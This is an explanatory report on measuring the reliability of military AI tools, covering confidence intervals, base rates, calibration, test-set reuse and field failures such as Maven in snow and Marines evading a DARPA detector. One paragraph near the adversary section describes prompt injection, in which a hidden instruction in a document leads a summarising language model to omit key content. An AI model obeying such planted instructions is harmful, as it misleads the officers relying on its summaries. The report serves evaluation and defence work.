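*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²

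This is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. Scores still need a baseline. If only 10% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers "10%" every time scores 0.09, which looks excellent, but those forecasts do not help anyone tell one crisis from another.

The output is useful to an operator because it is a probability. If a tool has assigned a 70% probability to each of 100 past events and about 70 of them happened, an analyst can use its 70% forecasts directly when deciding whether to act.

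Scoring forecasts against outcomes suits only part of intelligence work. Each question needs a deadline and an outcome that everyone can recognise, which excludes most questions about motives. A good warning can also score badly because it prevents the event it predicts. Old questions and their answers may be in a new language model's training text, while new questions may take so long to resolve that the vendor has already replaced the model. The 2011–2015 forecasting tournament tested people and ways of combining their judgements, so its results are not evidence about today's models.

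### How the sets compare

| Problem set | Realism | Ground truth | Openness | Evidence that scores predict performance in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xView (2018) | Real images, mostly civilian objects | Annotators' boxes, with expert checks on samples | Public, apart from the challenge's test data | None known |
| xView2 (2019) | Real disasters, but the same ones in training and test | Human labels on a damage scale | Public | None known |
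| MilBench (2024) | Language exercises and course questions | Army text and course answers | Closed | None known |
| EdgeRunner's sets (2025) | Plausible single questions | Doctrine, with checks by officers | Closed, with audits on request | None known |
| MA-Bench (2026) | Invented crises in the form of real staff papers | Experts' checklists | Public | None yet |
| IARPA questions (2011–2015) | Real events | The events themselves | Public questions, with no answers to leak | Fairly direct, because the test is the job, but for human forecasters |

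The last column is the weakest. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that a higher MA-Bench score means a better mission analysis. Their next step would be to have experts rate whole briefs against the source documents.

Evidence from cyber intelligence suggests that operators should not assume test scores predict performance at work. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *CyberThreat-Eval* that analysts rarely receive multiple-choice questions, so they built a test from a real team's workflow. The model sorts 488 articles by relevance, follows leads through 55 web pages and drafts a report. A survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), interprets the results as showing that scores on structured tests do not predict performance on this kind of open-ended work. This compares two kinds of test, not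 a test with daily operations, but it is a good reason not to choose a report-writing tool by its MilBench score.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, takes a similar view of AI agents. Its *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers, states that results from today's static benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance". The guide cites no measurements for this claim, but it draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA is asking researchers for tests that disrupt an agent's task midway and estimate both its average performance and its risk of rare, catastrophic failures.

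## How much a test score can prove

Every problem set is a sample of the problems a tool will be given, so a score only estimates how often the tool will be right. EdgeRunner's cyber test, for example, had too few questions to distinguish the performance of its model from that of GPT-5. The uncertainty from sample size is the easiest to calculate, but a score can also mislead if many of the problems are nearly identical, if the test had a different mix of conditions from the operator's work, or if the developers had already used the test many times.

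### Confidence intervals

Testers of the invented vehicle detector scored 400 clear-day alerts and found 380 correct, or 95%. Another 400 alerts from the same roads might have given 94% or 96%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual calculation, which starts from the standard error, a measure of how much a score typically varies from one sample to the next:

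standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

Here *s* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of problems. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For the detector, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/400), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 92.9% to 97.1%. The "95%" means that if testers repeated the test many times with fresh alerts, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many alerts.

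The formula is unreliable for small tests. If 19 of 20 alerts are correct, it gives an interval from 85% to 105%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. If all 20 are correct, the standard error is zero, as if the detector could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Position*, 2025) simulated 80,000 small tests in which they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 problems per test, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which has a longer formula but is included in standard statistical software. For 19 correct alerts out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%.

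A comparison between two tools needs its own interval. Suppose detector A finds 400 of 500 vehicles and detector B finds 380 of the same 500. If the testers treat the two scores as separate samples, the interval for A's four-point lead runs from about −1 to +9 points, so B could be the better detector. Miller recommends comparing the tools problem by problem instead. If A alone finds 40 of the vehicles, B alone finds 20, and the detectors give the same result on the other 440, the interval narrows to between 1 and 7 points, and the testers can conclude that A finds more.

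NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that such an interval might describe. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the set. Generalised accuracy is its performance on the larger population of similar questions, and it has a wider interval because the builders could have picked other questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. An analyst needs to know a model's generalised accuracy because she will use the model on images that were not in the test.

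### When a test finds no failures

Commanders often want to know how rarely a tool makes a grave mistake, such as labelling an ambulance as a missile launcher. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no such mistake. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

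(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without an error, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is under 3/n. After 300 such trials, they can claim a rate under 1%. A claim of "under one in 1,000" takes 3,000.

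Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Likewise, a record of no mistakes on ambulances means little if nobody checked the detector's labels against a list of where ambulances were parked.

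For very small samples, testers can solve the first equation exactly. For example, Patriot's nine intercepts in nine attempts put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or about 28%.

The 95% level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes a formula that works for other levels. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so a claim of "under 1%" takes about 460 trials without a failure. Allowing for one failure also raises the requirement, to about 475 trials for the same claim at 95% confidence, and testers have to choose that number in advance. If they plan 300 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 475, a tool with a true error rate of 1% has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

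The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. If only 12 of the 300 clean trials took place in snow, the upper limit on the failure rate in snow is about 22%.

### Why the number of test items can mislead

These calculations assume that each trial is independent, but video frames are not. A detector that misses a lorry in one frame because a tree hides half of it will probably miss it in the next frame too.

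Suppose a test has 3,000 frames, made up of 30 clips of 100 frames each, and that results within a clip have a correlation of 0.5 (0 would mean that one frame's result gives no information about another's, and 1 that all frames in a clip succeed or fail together). The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the score:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of frames per clip and *r* is the correlation. Here it is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The 3,000 frames carry as much information as 3,000/50.5, or about 59, independent observations. If the detector is right on 90% of the frames, the naive interval runs from 89% to 91%, but the corrected one runs from about 82% to 98%. If the detector makes no mistakes at all, the rule of three supports "under 5%", not "under 0.1%".

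Longer clips would hardly help. With 1,000 frames per clip, the test would have 30,000 frames but still be equivalent to only about 60 independent observations. Taking 10 frames from each of 300 clips would keep the total at 3,000 and raise the effective number to about 545. Testers with a fixed labelling budget should collect more scenes and label fewer frames from each.

Miller found the same problem in real tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions were worth roughly 1,000 independent ones. Another test, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in several languages to make 2,500 questions, had a standard error 1.88 times the naive figure. Miller's formula estimates the effect from the results, so testers need not guess the correlation.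 He recommends publishing the number of groups beside the number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues add that even the corrected intervals are too narrow when the test is small, so an interval based on 30 clips is still rough.

The defence problem set MA-Bench has 1,257 checklist items but only ten scenarios. A model that misunderstands one invented crisis may fail dozens of items for the same reason, so its score on an eleventh crisis is much less certain than it would be if the items were independent. Asking a language model the same question five times shows how much its answers vary, but it doesn't increase the number of different questions tested.

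### The same tool under a different operational profile

A detector's overall precision is the average of its precision in each condition, weighted by the share of alerts that come from that condition. The vehicle detector is correct on 95% of alerts in clear weather, 70% in dust and 40% in snow. Suppose that 90% of a cell's summer alerts come in clear weather, 8% in dust and 2% in snow. The share of correct alerts is

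0.90 × 95 + 0.08 × 70 + 0.02 × 40 = 91.9%

In winter the shares are 40%, 35% and 25%:

0.40 × 95 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.25 × 40 = 72.5%

The detector and its precision in each kind of weather are the same as before. But if the commander lets analysts act unchecked only when average precision is above 90%, the detector passes in summer and fails in winter.

The winter figure is also less certain. Suppose the testers scored 400 alerts in clear weather, 50 in dust and 20 in snow. The summer average would then have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, and the winter average about 7, because it depends more on the small dust and snow samples. Testing more clear-weather alerts would barely reduce the winter margin. A cell that expects a hard winter should ask for more tests in dust and snow.

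The shares have to be shares of alerts, which can differ from shares of days. If 8% of days are dusty but the detector raises twice as many alerts on a dusty day as on other days, dust accounts for about 15% of alerts. A cell can count the alerts in each condition from its own log. If it is moving to a new area and has no log, it can say only that overall precision will lie between that of the worst condition (40%) and that of the best (95%), provided that the test covered every condition in the new area.

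### Rare targets

The proportion of images that contain a target can matter more than the weather. A second invented detector finds 95% of targets and falsely flags 2% of empty images. Its results depend on where a unit uses it:

| | Half of the images hold a target | One image in 1,000 holds a target |
|---|---|---|
| Images searched | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Targets found | 475 of 500 | 95 of 100 |
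| False alarms | 10 | 1,998 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 98% | 4.5% |

In general, if a share *b* of images hold a target (the base rate), the detector finds a share *d* of the targets and it falsely flags a share *f* of the empty images, then

precision = *bd*/(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Problem sets usually contain a much higher proportion of targets than real imagery, because otherwise the builders would have to label 100,000 images to get 100 targets. The precision measured on such a set therefore doesn't apply in the field, but the detection rate and the false-alarm rate still apply if the images are otherwise similar. An operator can put those two rates into the formula with her own base rate to calculate the precision she should expect.

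The second detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.01% to reach 90% precision when one image in 1,000 holds a target. By the rule of three, proving a rate that low would require testing the detector on more than 28,000 empty images without a false alarm.

The detector can still be useful with a precision of 4.5%. It reduces 100,000 images to 2,093, which an analyst may have time to look through, and these include 95 of the 100 targets. A second sensor with the same error rates could check each alert. About 69% of the alerts that passed both sensors would be correct, but only if the sensors make independent mistakes. A decoy that fools both would break that assumption.

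Developers can make the problem worse by rewarding the wrong measure. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards a high probability of detection, training will penalise missed attacks heavily and increase false alarms, possibly until the system is unusable. Suppose the detector samples the air every ten minutes and falsely flags 2% of clean samples. Soldiers would put on their masks needlessly about three times a day, and might well start ignoring the alarm.

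### Checking the tool's own confidence scores

Many detectors attach a confidence score to each alert. These scores are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the alerts marked "90%" are correct. (Calibrated trust, by contrast, concerns the operator's expectations.) An analyst could compare calibrated scores directly with her threshold for acting, without a further calculation. But the scores a model computes may not match its actual success rate.

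To check, testers group alerts with similar scores and count how many in each group are correct. Suppose the results for 400 alerts are:

| Detector's confidence | Average score | Alerts | Correct | 95% interval for the share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 60% | 100 | 55% | 45–64% |
| 70–90% | 80% | 100 | 66% | 56–75% |
| Over 90% | 96% | 200 | 82% | 76–87% |

The detector is overconfident in the two higher groups, where the average score is well above the interval. In the lowest group, the five-point gap could be chance. The average gap, a common summary, is about 12 points when weighted by the number of alerts in each group. It does not show the most serious problem, which is that an analyst who acts on alerts scored above 90% without checking them will be wrong on 18% of them.

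Overconfident scores can still rank alerts usefully, since alerts in the highest-scoring group are correct most often. The developers can correct the scores by fitting a conversion, so that the screen shows "82%" where the model computes 96%. They should fit the conversion on one set of alerts, and testers should check it on another.

A detector that marked every alert "92%" would be well calibrated over the summer, but operators could not tell from its scores whether it was less accurate in snow. Testers should therefore repeat the calibration check within each condition.

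Calibration also changes when targets are rarer in use than in the test. Suppose half the test images hold a target, and the images scored "90%" include nine targets for every empty image. If one image in 1,000 holds a target in use, there are 999 empty images for every target, instead of one. Images scored "90%" would then include nine targets for every 999 empty images, so fewer than 1% of them would hold a target.

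### Reusing a test set

Developers can inflate their scores on a hidden test without seeing the problems. For example, a test might have 1,000 images, half of which contain a target, and report only the total number of correct yes-or-no answers. A vendor submits 400 sets of answers produced by tossing a coin. About half of these sets score slightly above 50% by luck. The vendor keeps those, reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all 400 sets for each image. The combined answers will score about 69% on the test. On new images, the same method would score about 50%, because its answers are still based on coin tosses.

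An honest developer who tests one version after another does the same thing less efficiently. Some of the changes that raise the score improve the detector, and others happen to suit these 1,000 images. Sequestering the data, as NIST does in its new evaluation programme, does not prevent this, because each score still reveals a little about the data.

The ordinary confidence interval does not allow for this. If testers score 20 versions that the developers fixed in advance, they can widen the interval from 1.96 standard errors either side to about 3. For the vehicle detector, with 380 correct alerts out of 400, the margin would grow from about 2.1 to 3.3 percentage points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing tests of language models, produces tables with corrections for comparing many models. The wider interval isn't enough if the developers design each version after seeing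 the previous one's score.

The surest remedy is to take the final score from problems on which the developers have never received a result. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing calls for the independent test set to become more comprehensive over time, and for test plans to define how it will grow. Testers could report scores on the new problems separately. If the new problems are as difficult as the old ones, a clear drop in scores would be the same warning sign as a gap between scores on public and hidden problems.

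### The report an operator needs

An operator given only a single percentage cannot do most of these calculations. ExecutiveGov reports that a NIST draft on benchmark evaluations recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against extending claims beyond a benchmark's intended scope. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, describing a learned system's reliability may also mean giving decision makers more information than has been standard.

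For the vehicle detector, the main part of such a report could fit in a small table. Each alert comes from a different scene, so the results are roughly independent:

| Conditions | Correct alerts (95% interval) | Vehicles found (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 380 of 400, 95% (92–97%) | 95 of 120, 79% (71–85%) |
| Dust | 35 of 50, 70% (56–81%) | Not measured |
| Snow, open ground | 8 of 20, 40% (22–61%) | Not measured |
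| Snow, forest | Not tested | Not tested |
| Night | Not tested | Not tested |
| Vehicles under netting | Not tested | Not tested |

The report should also give the software version, how many times the developers had received scores on the same problems, and how common vehicles were in the test (here, they appeared on 1.2% of clear-day tiles).

A wide interval can be enough for a decision. The snow result comes from only 20 alerts, but the whole interval lies far below a 90% threshold, so analysts know not to act on snow alerts without checking them. If the commander raised the threshold to 95%, the clear-weather interval would include the threshold, and 400 alerts would no longer be enough to show whether clear-weather alerts meet it.

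Samples as small as the one for snow are common in defence. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) lists limited sample sizes, time and money among the constraints on testing, and proposes combining evidence from contractor, developmental and operational tests. If developmental testers had scored another 60 snow alerts from the same version of the detector on similar images, the two groups could pool their results. If those 60 came from staged or simulated scenes, the report should list them in a separate row, because such scenes may be easier for the detector.

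Without the "not tested" rows, an analyst might assume that the detector can handle any image that looks easy to her. In NIST's analysis of a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models. Image detectors may differ, but the result is a reason not to guess. Software could also warn her when an image falls outside the tested conditions. The guidebook describes monitors that check whether an input resembles the training and test data and, if it does not, switch to a simpler but more dependable model. Testers would then have to measure how often the monitor is wrong.

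## Why tools do worse in the field than in testing

A confidence interval around a test score accounts only for chance in the choice of test problems. A detector's accuracy can fall far below that interval in the field because the images look different, the enemy reacts or another program sends it bad data. Fielded reliability, meaning how often a tool performs its task correctly in real operations, is harder to measure than a test score because the correct answer in many operational cases never becomes known. The best-known public cases therefore come from experiments, exercises and officials' remarks, and few include enough detail to check.

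### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a tool was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. It can change the inputs, how often each kind of target appears, or what the labels mean.

A shift in inputs occurs when the images change but an expert would label them by the same rules, such as when snow covers a lorry. Training corrected the detector's errors only on the images in the training set, so nothing constrained its answers on images unlike those.

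When frequencies shift, each kind of image looks as it did before, but targets become rarer or more common, which changes the detector's precision. If its detection and false-alarm rates hold, a unit can estimate the new frequency without knowing any correct answers. Let *d* be the share of targets found, *f* the share of empty images falsely flagged and *b* the unknown share of images that hold a target. The share of all images that produce an alert is

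*a* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*

which rearranges to

*b* = (*a* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

The invented detector finds 95% of targets and falsely flags 2% of empty images. If it raises 300 alerts on 10,000 images, *a* is 3% and *b* is about 1.1%, so roughly a third of the alerts should be correct. But 300 alerts could also mean that there are no targets and snow has raised the false-alarm rate to 3%. The alert count is the same in both cases, but an analyst can tell them apart by checking 30 of the alerts. She should find about ten real targets in the first case and none in the second.

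The correct label for the same image can change over time. If a friendly unit captures 20 enemy tanks and starts driving them, a detector that correctly labeled that model "enemy" before the capture will now mislabel those 20. Software that watches for unfamiliar images will not raise a warning, because the tanks look the same as they did in the training data. More training on the old labels would reinforce the mistake, so someone has to change the labels or give the detector another input, such as the positions of friendly units.

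### The Air Force target-recognition experiment

A 2021 Air Force experiment shows how badly a change in inputs can mislead an operator. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, describing the experiment. A targeting program first used data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but that its own estimate was 90%. He blamed the training data.

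The 90% was the program's own estimate, not a score from an earlier test. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program had performed well in perfect conditions but gives no figure, so the size of the drop is unknown. Simpson also did not say how many trials were run. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, and any of them could have caused most of the drop. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Defense One described a test.

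Simple arithmetic shows how a program can be so confident and so wrong. A basic classifier multiplies each feature of an image by a weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a confidence:

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

If *z* is 2.2, the confidence is 90%. If a new sensor produces higher contrast, which doubles every feature, *z* becomes 4.4 and the confidence rises to 99%, although the object looks no more like a missile than before. The formula measures how strongly the features favour one answer over another, not how closely the image resembles the training data. Larger networks calculate their features in more complicated ways, but many end with this kind of step.

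An analyst who trusted the program's reported confidence would make harmful mistakes. Under the reliance rule, if a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, acting without checking breaks even at a 90% chance of being correct. If only 25% of alerts are correct, each unchecked action does an average net harm of 6.5 times the good done by a correct one (0.25 − 0.75 × 9 = −6.5).

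### Maven in snow

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Project Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on the project, says in the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that American staff gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find vehicles. Manson gives no accuracy figures from before or after the retraining.

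Bloomberg published some figures in 2024. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and only 30% in snow, according to a summary in the Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. These figures suggest that the retraining had not solved the problem with snow. They also leave out several things an analyst would want to know:

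- There is no score for soldiers in snow, so the 54-point gap between 84% and 30% may compare people in good conditions with software in bad ones.
- It is unclear whether the 60% includes the snowy images. If it does, and they made up a fifth of the total, Maven's accuracy on the rest was 67.5%.
- Identifying tanks correctly is only half the task. The figures do not show how often either the soldiers or the software mistook something else for a tank.

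Comparable figures from later years are scarce. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since accredited two models for analysing imagery, one of them within its Maven programme, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. The agency created formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card to do this. Accreditation means that a model met these criteria, but an analyst would still need the model card to learn whether anyone had tested the model in snow.

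### Accidental cues

A detector can also score well for a reason unrelated to the target, like the one that recognised fresh gravel instead of lorries. Suppose half the images in a training set show launchers, and soldiers photographed nearly all of those at midday. As a result, overall brightness predicts whether an image shows a launcher 98% of the time. The launcher's outline predicts it only 90% of the time, because some launchers are half hidden. An algorithm that minimises errors will tend to rely on brightness. If the developers reserve test images from the same collection, the detector will score about 98% on those as well. In operations, launchers appear at all hours, so a detector that relied on brightness alone would do no better than chance.

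The most famous story about such a mistake is probably a legend. In a common version, researchers train a neural network to find camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It classifies their photographs perfectly but fails in the Army's own tests, because they had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collects versions dating back to 1992 and finds that they contradict each other. In some, the network has learned the time of day, and in another, a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. In others, its task is to tell American tanks from Russian ones. Gwern searched for years without finding a primary source.

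The story seems to have begun with a question at a conference. In an email quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalls a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern found no sign that anyone followed up on this hypothesis. According to an update to jefftk's *Detecting Tanks*, the research in question may be a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall. Gwern concludes that the original researchers had built their dataset in a way that avoided the problem.

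Better-attested examples exist. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, recalled in a 2011 video that a friend had trained an early network to tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the two groups ended with different kinds of notes, so the corner of the page was enough to tell them apart. His friend checked and agreed. (Minsky told the tank story as fact in the same video, so his memory deserves some caution.)

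Another popular example, a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, is real but was deliberate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the network badly in 2016 to find out whether people would notice. Once people saw which parts of each image had driven the answer, almost all identified the snow, and their trust in the network fell substantially. That result supports having analysts check images with those parts highlighted before anyone fields a detector. The check works best for cues that a person can recognise, such as snow, and a faint pattern of sensor noise would be much harder to spot.

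### Models that tie on the test

Even without an obvious false cue, training data can leave open which of several models is best. Researchers call this underspecification. A pair of formulas shows the problem:

*y* = *x*

*y* = *x* + 0.1*x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

For any *x* between 0 and 2, the two formulas give results that differ by less than 0.04. If all the training and test data lie in that range, a little measurement noise makes it impossible to choose between them. At *x* = 10, the first gives 10 and the second gives 82.

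The Department of Defense manual warns that the same training inputs can produce different models on different runs. Suppose developers train two vehicle detectors on the same images, with different random starting values. Each finds 80% of the vehicles in the images reserved for testing. In low winter sun, one finds 72% and the other 45%. None of the reserved images were taken in low winter sun, so the developers had no reason to prefer either detector and may have chosen the worse one.

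The developers could have learned of the danger before winter without labelling any new images. If the two detectors give different yes-or-no answers on 200 of 1,000 winter images, one of them must be wrong on each of those 200. That makes at least 200 errors in 2,000 answers, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The true rate may be higher because both detectors can make the same mistake. The developers can't tell from these disagreements which detector is better, but they can tell which images to label first.

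### An enemy who looks for the weakness

An enemy can deliberately create the conditions in which a detector works worst, while snow creates them only by chance. Suppose each disguise has a 10% chance of fooling a detector and an enemy unit can try 20 unrelated disguises. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Once the unit finds one that works, it can use that disguise every time. The operator can then learn little from the detector's average score, because the enemy decides which cases come up.

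Eight US Marines did this in a DARPA trial. Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the system came from DARPA's Squad X programme, which aimed to improve a squad's awareness of its surroundings. Engineers spent six days training the algorithm. DARPA then challenged the Marines to touch a robot without being detected.

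*U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (PetaPixel, 2023) relays an account that Phil Root, DARPA's deputy director, gave Scharre of eight Marines who tried to get past an AI detector. All eight succeeded, and they needed only a day to work out how. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and others pretended to be trees. The Marines under the box were giggling, which a human sentry would probably have noticed, but the detector had learned to recognise people by their appearance in its training images.

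The trial was small, and the public account of it comes from one official's recollection. If the eight attempts had been independent, they would put the detector's success rate against such tricks below about 31%, with 95% confidence, but some of the Marines worked in pairs. The result does not show how the detector performed against people who walked normally, but it does show that a few days of training on ordinary behaviour gave little protection against people who were trying to avoid detection. The obvious remedy is to have soldiers attack the detector before the enemy does, add their successful tricks to the training data, and then have a new group of soldiers try.

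An enemy can deceive different tools in different ways. It can park an inflatable tank to cause a false alarm in a tool that detects vehicles, or hide an instruction in a document that a language model will summarise. If the model follows the instruction as if it came from the user, the summary a staff officer receives may leave out the most important paragraph. Testers will not see this failure if they use only documents without hidden instructions.

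### Bad sensors and slow networks

The detector's view of the same scene can also be worse in the field than in testing. Manson describes an attempt to use Maven algorithms on American drone boats to recognise Chinese warships. The developers collected a lot of imagery of Chinese vessels, and demonstration videos showed the algorithms identifying destroyers. But Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the algorithm sometimes lost track of the ship when ocean spray hit the lens. A small boat's camera sits close to the water, so its operators should expect spray.

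Networks degrade images as well. A drone may shrink its video to fit through a weak radio link. If it halves the picture's width and height, a lorry that covered 60 pixels covers 15. Delay causes errors even when the image is perfect and the detector is right about it. If an alert arrives two minutes late, a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will be two kilometres away, and a patrol sent to the reported position would miss it.

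Russian jamming had a larger effect on drones in Ukraine. Anduril, an American company that makes drones and military software, says many drones there had effective hit rates of only 10 to 15% under intense electronic warfare early in the conflict. Its own Altius and Ghost drones struggled too. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company put engineers beside Ukrainian units and redesigned Ghost. Anduril says the new version met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic warfare tests. The hit rates are for whole drones, many with little or no AI, so they do not measure how well any model recognises targets.

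Testers can reproduce many of these conditions cheaply by blurring, shrinking and delaying recorded video in steps. They can then plot the share of vehicles the detector finds at each step. An operator can learn from this, for example, that the detector is useful down to a certain image size and worthless below it. Jamming and sea spray need outdoor trials, because simulations may leave out how a real lens or radio behaves.

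### Parts that do not work together

A system can fail even when its detector works. In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels. Personnel worked overnight and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. The Wall Street Journal reported the failure that November, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post critical of Anduril, reproduces the main passage. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled.

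The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. In a follow-up report that the Journal saw, four sailors accused the company's representatives of misguiding the military and alleged repeated safety and security violations. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

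Anduril does not dispute that boats had to be towed in, and blames a software fault that it says it fixed before testing resumed. The company argues that large integration events, which combine systems built on different assumptions, are the right place for such faults to appear. Neither side has published the technical cause. Because the boats rejected their inputs, the fault probably lay in how the programs exchanged commands or in the programs' settings. A problem set that tested only whether the boats could recognise other ships would not have exposed it.

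Other companies' products have had similar trouble on Navy drone boats. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project*, a Reuters report, describes a test off California in which one boat stalled and another struck it and vaulted over its deck. In another test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. An anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software.

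The number of possible connections between programs grows faster than the number of programs. Five programs can form 10 pairs, and ten can form 45. Even if each company tests its own program thoroughly, some pairs may go untested.

Integration also includes what the operator sees on screen. Maven's first algorithms in Somalia examined each frame of drone video separately, so the marks around objects flickered on and off. They also marked nearly everything in view. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the algorithms. A frame-by-frame score can hide flicker. A detector that misses every tenth frame and one that misses the last tenth of a clip both find the object in 90% of frames, but the first flickers throughout. Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work and helped them adjust how the software displayed its results. Eventually an algorithm spotted a person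 hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

Serious accidents often combine several of these causes. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Royal Air Force inquiry blamed the way the system classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation, and other technical and procedural factors, so a better classifier would have removed only one of the causes.

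### Finding the cause and reducing the loss

A unit needs to know why its detector is doing badly before it can choose a remedy. It can begin by running two copies of the detector, the one that testers scored and the one on its own computers, on the original test images and on a labelled sample of its own. Suppose they find these shares of vehicles:

| | Original test images | The unit's images |
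|---|---|---|
| Copy that testers scored | 80% | 60% |
| Copy on the unit's computers | 72% | 54% |

The unit's copy of the tool scores 8 points lower than the tested copy on the same images, so the installation is at fault. Someone may have compressed the model, or another program may be sending it colours in the wrong order. The remaining 18 points of the drop from 80% to 54% come from the unit's images. An engineer can repair the installation in days, but the new images may require new training data.

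Retraining on images from the new conditions is the most direct remedy for a shift in inputs, and the effort in Ukraine shows that developers can do it quickly when they have images from the war. Before a war, they often lack the images they need. Militaries may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and they cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles as easily as a car company photographs pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images, according to Defense One. These help only if they resemble real images in the ways that matter for detection. If every artificial missile has slightly sharper edges than its background, the detector may learn to look for sharp edges, another accidental cue.

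More images will not help if the label's meaning has changed, spray covers the lens or the boats reject their commands. These problems need other remedies. Sometimes the simplest is to restrict the tool's use, for example by switching off its alerts in snow until someone has tested a better version.

The public evidence is too old to give a general estimate of how much accuracy a detector loses in the field today. The Air Force experiment is five years old, Bloomberg's figures for Maven date from 2024, and developers have had time to replace the models in both. Newer models may lose less accuracy, but a unit needs to test them with its own sensor and terrain to find out. Software updates after the test can also change how much accuracy is lost.

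### When a lower score in the field is acceptable

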